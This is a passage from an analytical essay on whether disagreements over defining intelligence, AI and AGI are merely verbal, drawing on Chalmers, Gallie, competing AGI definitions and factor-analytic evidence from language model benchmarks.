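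One way to test whether a dispute is about words is to ban the disputed word and see whether any disagreement remains. Without the word "planet", people who disagree about whether Pluto is one have little left to dispute, whereas people who disagree about whether a defendant is a murderer can still disagree about whether he held the knife. For disputes of the form "What is X?", Chalmers gives each side's meaning its own label, such as intelligence₁ for achieving goals and intelligence₂ for predicting accurately. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likewise suggests that separate terms for each facet of intelligence would make debates more precise.

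Chalmers allows one exception, for words too basic to replace. In a language whose only moral word was "good", banning it would leave people unable to state a real moral disagreement. "Intelligent" is probably not such a word, since researchers have offered dozens of ways to replace it.

Some disputes about words have consequences, although Cohnitz (2020) notes in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that it would seem right to declare a merely verbal dispute over. A court has to decide what "murder" covers, and people treat an act differently once they call it "torture".

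### A regression, a predictor and a recommender

Two statisticians can agree about everything linear regression does, including that somebody else has to choose its variables, and still disagree about whether it is AI. *A.I. go by many names* (Dahlke, 2024) shows how this can happen. Regression meets a common definition of AI if the goal is to produce an estimate from a model that somebody has already specified, but not if the goal is to develop its own model of the world. The calculation is the same in both cases, so the statisticians' disagreement is about words.

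Even if a bank and a regulator stopped using the term "AI", they could still disagree about whether a bank that scores loan applicants by regression should have the same duties as one that uses a neural network. That is a question of legal scope, and the answer depends on what the duties would do for applicants and what they would cost. But the bank can't drop the term, because EU law uses it to define which systems the duties cover.

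People who disagree about whether a pretrained next-word predictor is intelligent can both be right. Someone who says yes may mean that it predicts text extremely well, and someone who says no may mean that it needed an enormous amount of text to learn. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) describes a similar argument in 2023, when researchers claimed to see "sparks" of general intelligence in an early version of GPT-4. People largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether that counted as general intelligence.

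Often, however, a question of fact remains. One person expects the predictor to fail on problems unlike anything in its training text, and the other expects it to succeed. They can test it on such problems. The sceptic might accept a good result and still say that the model doesn't really understand. If she means that it would fail in some other situation, they can test that too. If she means that it has no conscious experience, the disagreement may be real even though neither of them knows how to settle it.

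Suppose two engineers agree that the harmful click-maximiser learns from data, gets more clicks than any rival and leaves its users worse off by their own standards. One of them, an admirer of Russell, refuses to call it AI. If they stop using the word, the remaining questions are whether anyone should build such a machine and whether researchers should count it as a success. Better evidence of harm might change the other engineer's mind, but the two could agree on all the facts and still want different things from the field. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) hold that what is worth building, by whom and for what purposes, is a question about values. A persuasive definition might win the argument for Russell's admirer, but only by hiding that the engineers disagree about aims.

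Chalmers argues that once people agree about the properties of intelligence₁ and intelligence₂, asking which is *really* intelligence, as either engineer might, amounts to asking how a community uses a word. A linguist can investigate that. He would rather ask what role somebody wants intelligence to play. For example, a hospital needs good predictions if it wants accurate diagnoses, but it needs a machine that achieves goals if it wants a robot to restock its shelves.

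This advice is easier to follow in a seminar than in public. *Chalmers's Subscript Gambit, the Importance of Topics, and Lack of Control* objects that the method assumes people control what their words mean. A committee can write "AI₂" throughout its report, but voters and investors will still read it as "AI". The paper also objects that Chalmers has no theory of topics, so he can't explain when two people with different definitions are still discussing the same subject.

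### A championship without a referee

The philosopher W. B. Gallie thought that some disputes about words are both endless and reasonable. He imagined a championship in a game like skittles, in which some teams specialise in speed and others in direction or spin. There are no points and no referee. The champions are whichever team plays best, and each team's supporters insist that theirs does. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, argued that "art" and "democracy" work in much the same way. He gave seven conditions for a concept of this kind:

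1. It credits somebody or something with a valued achievement.
2. The achievement has several parts.
3. People can reasonably rank the parts differently.
4. What counts as the achievement can change with circumstances in ways nobody can predict.
5. Each side knows that others contest its use of the word, and has some appreciation of their criteria.
6. All sides take their use from an exemplar, an original example whose authority they accept.
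7. Competition between the sides plausibly helps to sustain or develop what was good in the exemplar.

The last two conditions are meant to separate contested concepts from muddled ones, because without a shared exemplar the teams might be playing different games.

"Intelligence" meets the first five conditions fairly well. It is a word of praise and covers learning, reasoning, prediction and action, which researchers rank differently. Wang and Chollet, for example, put learning above finished skill. Deep Blue's victory changed what people were willing to count as intelligence, and researchers regularly quote one another's definitions to attack them. "AI system", as a statute uses it, fits much less well, because the label brings legal duties rather than praise, and a company may prefer that its product not qualify.

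The exemplar is harder to find. Aguilera Briones thinks that intelligence has several of Gallie's properties but leaves this condition open. The gap matters a good deal if Evnine (2014), in *Essentially Contested Concepts and Semantic Externalism*, is right that the exemplar is the key to Gallie's theory, though other interpreters play it down. The obvious candidate is the human mind. The Dartmouth proposal of 1955 described machines behaving in ways people would call intelligent in a human, and Turing's test uses the same standard. But several participants in the current debate over definitions reject that standard. They may accept that people are intelligent without accepting that people set the standard for what intelligence should be.

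Competition has arguably helped. Researchers who borrowed tests from human psychology found that models with vast knowledge had poor long-term memory, and Chollet's puzzles exposed trouble with novelty that later models have largely overcome. Neither group would have found both weaknesses on its own. But Gallie himself warned that such competition can do more harm than good.

Chalmers's test would remove much of the quarrel over the championship, since everybody can agree which team bowls fastest and which bowls straightest. The supporters would still disagree about which team best carries on the exemplar's way of playing. They can give reasons, but they have no agreed method for deciding who is right. Gallie thought that scientists do have such methods for most rival hypotheses. If intelligence is contested in his sense, building more capable machines won't end the argument about what intelligence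 is.

### Definitions of general intelligence

Some of the fiercest recent disputes are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with abilities as broad as a person's. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call intelligence a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates, like health. They find that each definition of AGI they examine involves a choice about values. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work", which treats other work as less important. The Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed testing whether a machine could enter an average American home and make coffee. A laboratory that adopted his test would presumably spend more on robotic hands. Researchers at Google DeepMind left physical tasks out of their definition without explaining why.

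Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues raise many of the same concerns in a later paper, *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025). They argue that the shared term creates an illusion of consensus, so that people who want different things believe they are working towards one goal. They also accuse proposals such as Legg and Hutter's of presenting choices about values as purely technical. This is partly fair, although Legg and Hutter are open about several of their choices. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend pluralism, with researchers pursuing many specific goals. If the field needs a unifying goal, they suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings", which is close to Russell's aim but doesn't require redefining intelligence.

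Aguilera Briones shows how much can depend on the choice of definition. The paper sorts definitions of AGI by what they count as an achievement and applies them to the claim that generative systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many mental tasks.

| What the definition counts | Verdict, on evidence from 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | AGI, if the chosen tasks are broad enough |
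| Replacing paid workers | Undecided without evidence of broad replacement |
| Place on a scale of depth and breadth | Only "emerging" AGI |
| Matching an adult's whole range of mental abilities | Not shown, because of weaknesses such as long-term memory |
| Learning new skills efficiently | Not shown, because the best entry in a 2025 contest solved 24% of the puzzles |

A sixth position refuses to give a verdict, on the grounds that no single definition is available or desirable.

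Two of these definitions can use the same standard, the well-educated adult, and still disagree, because one counts the tasks on which the machine outperforms the adult and the other requires it to match the adult on every major ability. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects to the standard itself, because people differ so much in education, culture and access to tools that "human-level" has no clear reference point.

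The table doesn't show that definitions decide everything. Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, and the evidence is now dated. A definition determines which evidence matters, but new evidence can change a verdict while the definition stays the same. GPT-6 Astra's later success on ARC-AGI-3, for example, is a reason to recheck the last row.

Whoever sets the definition of AGI also decides when people can say it has arrived, which may affect investments and trigger regulation. Aguilera Briones asks who wrote a definition, who profits from the result of applying it, who certifies that result and who may change the rules. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) points out that many of the definitions come from the companies that build the systems. This doesn't make them wrong, but a public authority should be wary of adopting one.

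### Stating the purpose

One response to these hidden choices is to write the purpose into the definition. Dahlke calls this a sociotechnical definition, because it covers both how a technology works and what people want it for. For example, a light bulb's goal is to emit light, while its purpose is to illuminate places where people are. Dahlke defines AI as digital systems with varying autonomy that process inputs, infer concepts and generate outputs "for explicit or implicit objectives". In this definition, the purpose of fulfilling those objectives is "to automate human labor and/or augment human intelligence".

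This definition handles the harmful recommender better than Russell's. The recommender does the work of an editor who chooses films, so it counts as AI whether or not Theo is better off. But the purpose of saving labour excludes very little, since a pocket calculator also saves labour. The definition excludes the calculator because it doesn't infer concepts, and Dahlke uses the same requirement to separate regression from neural networks. The definition also keeps the OECD's clause about objectives, so it adds people's purposes to the machine's objectives without replacing them. Its main advantage is that it makes the purpose explicit, so a trade union that dislikes the automation of labour can see what it is objecting to.

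### The case for one best definition

Some researchers think one definition would work better than the others, though pluralists can make the choice sound like a matter of taste. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) require a definition of the field's aim to be feasible, consistent and measurable. They reject Legg and Hutter's definition because no machine with finite resources can do well in every computable environment. They also reject definitions based on human abilities, because people aren't general. They say even Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, since it isn't hard to write programs that play far better. They want the field to aim for machines that can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do, and can also take on tasks that people can't do. They would measure progress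 by how quickly a machine adapts to new tasks.

They answer the charge that this is merely semantics by saying that semantics matters a great deal when defining the aim of a whole field, which seems right. Their objection to Legg and Hutter is weaker, because a scale can be useful even if nothing reaches the top. Using the word "important" also reintroduces the choice about values, since somebody has to decide which tasks are important.

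Part of Goldfeder and colleagues' disagreement with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, may be about words. Hassabis says that brains are extremely general because they could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have little of each and handle only a tiny share of possible problems. Both claims could be true. The remaining question would be whether engineers should build one broad system or many specialised ones, which they can investigate by building both.

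Another argument for a single definition is that it might pick out a real kind, a group whose members share an underlying nature that explains many of their features. This is partly why the biologists' concept of "fish" did better than the everyday one. Chalmers allows that one property may play all the roles people care about, though he thinks this is rare. In *From Scientific Controversies to Structured Understandings*, Rosenbloom (2026) finds that existing definitions of intelligence concern three different things: acting rationally now, improving over a lifetime, and having a long list of capacities that includes language, feelings and purposefulness. He tentatively proposes that they have adaptivity in common, relying so far on published definitions and his own judgement. But a notion broad enough to cover all three may also cover a thermostat.

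Some statistical evidence suggests that intelligence is a real kind. In people, scores on very different mental tests tend to rise and fall together, and a single factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found a similar pattern in language models. One factor accounted for 90% of the variation in 19 models' scores on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming. Some of this arose because newer models are better at everything, but the figure was still 77% after he removed that trend.

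The factor seemed to weaken in later models. On four of the tests, it explained 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024, when models that reason at length began to appear. The later group contained just four models, so the drop is weak evidence at best. Beneath the general factor, Krakauer also found that hard mathematics grouped with hard science, and simple arithmetic with programming.

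Even a strong factor needn't be a single ability. Pupils at a well-funded school may do better in both French and physics without any one talent that explains it. Likewise, language models have mostly learned from much the same text. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make the general point that this kind of analysis can show that a common cause is possible but can't rule out the alternatives.

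Better evidence would be a factor that also appeared in machines built on different principles and trained on different data, and that predicted their scores on tests written later. The evidence would be stronger still if researchers found the mechanism responsible, weakened it, and saw performance fall on all the tests. Even if "intelligence" named a real kind, "AI" might not. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (2026) argues that "AI" seems to refer to one technology without picking out any clearly bounded class of things. A real kind wouldn't settle the other disputes either, just as a fishing treaty can cover whales even though biologists don't class them as fish.

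Similar experiments could show whether goals are part of what intelligence is. Researchers could give the same new problems to a plain predictor and to one that a small program has turned into an agent, as in Ines's kitchen robot. If the plain predictor learned and reasoned just as well, the result would count against including goals in the definition of intelligence. If it fell behind wherever learning required choosing what to try next, even though both systems had the same information available, defenders of goal-based definitions would have better evidence than they have now.
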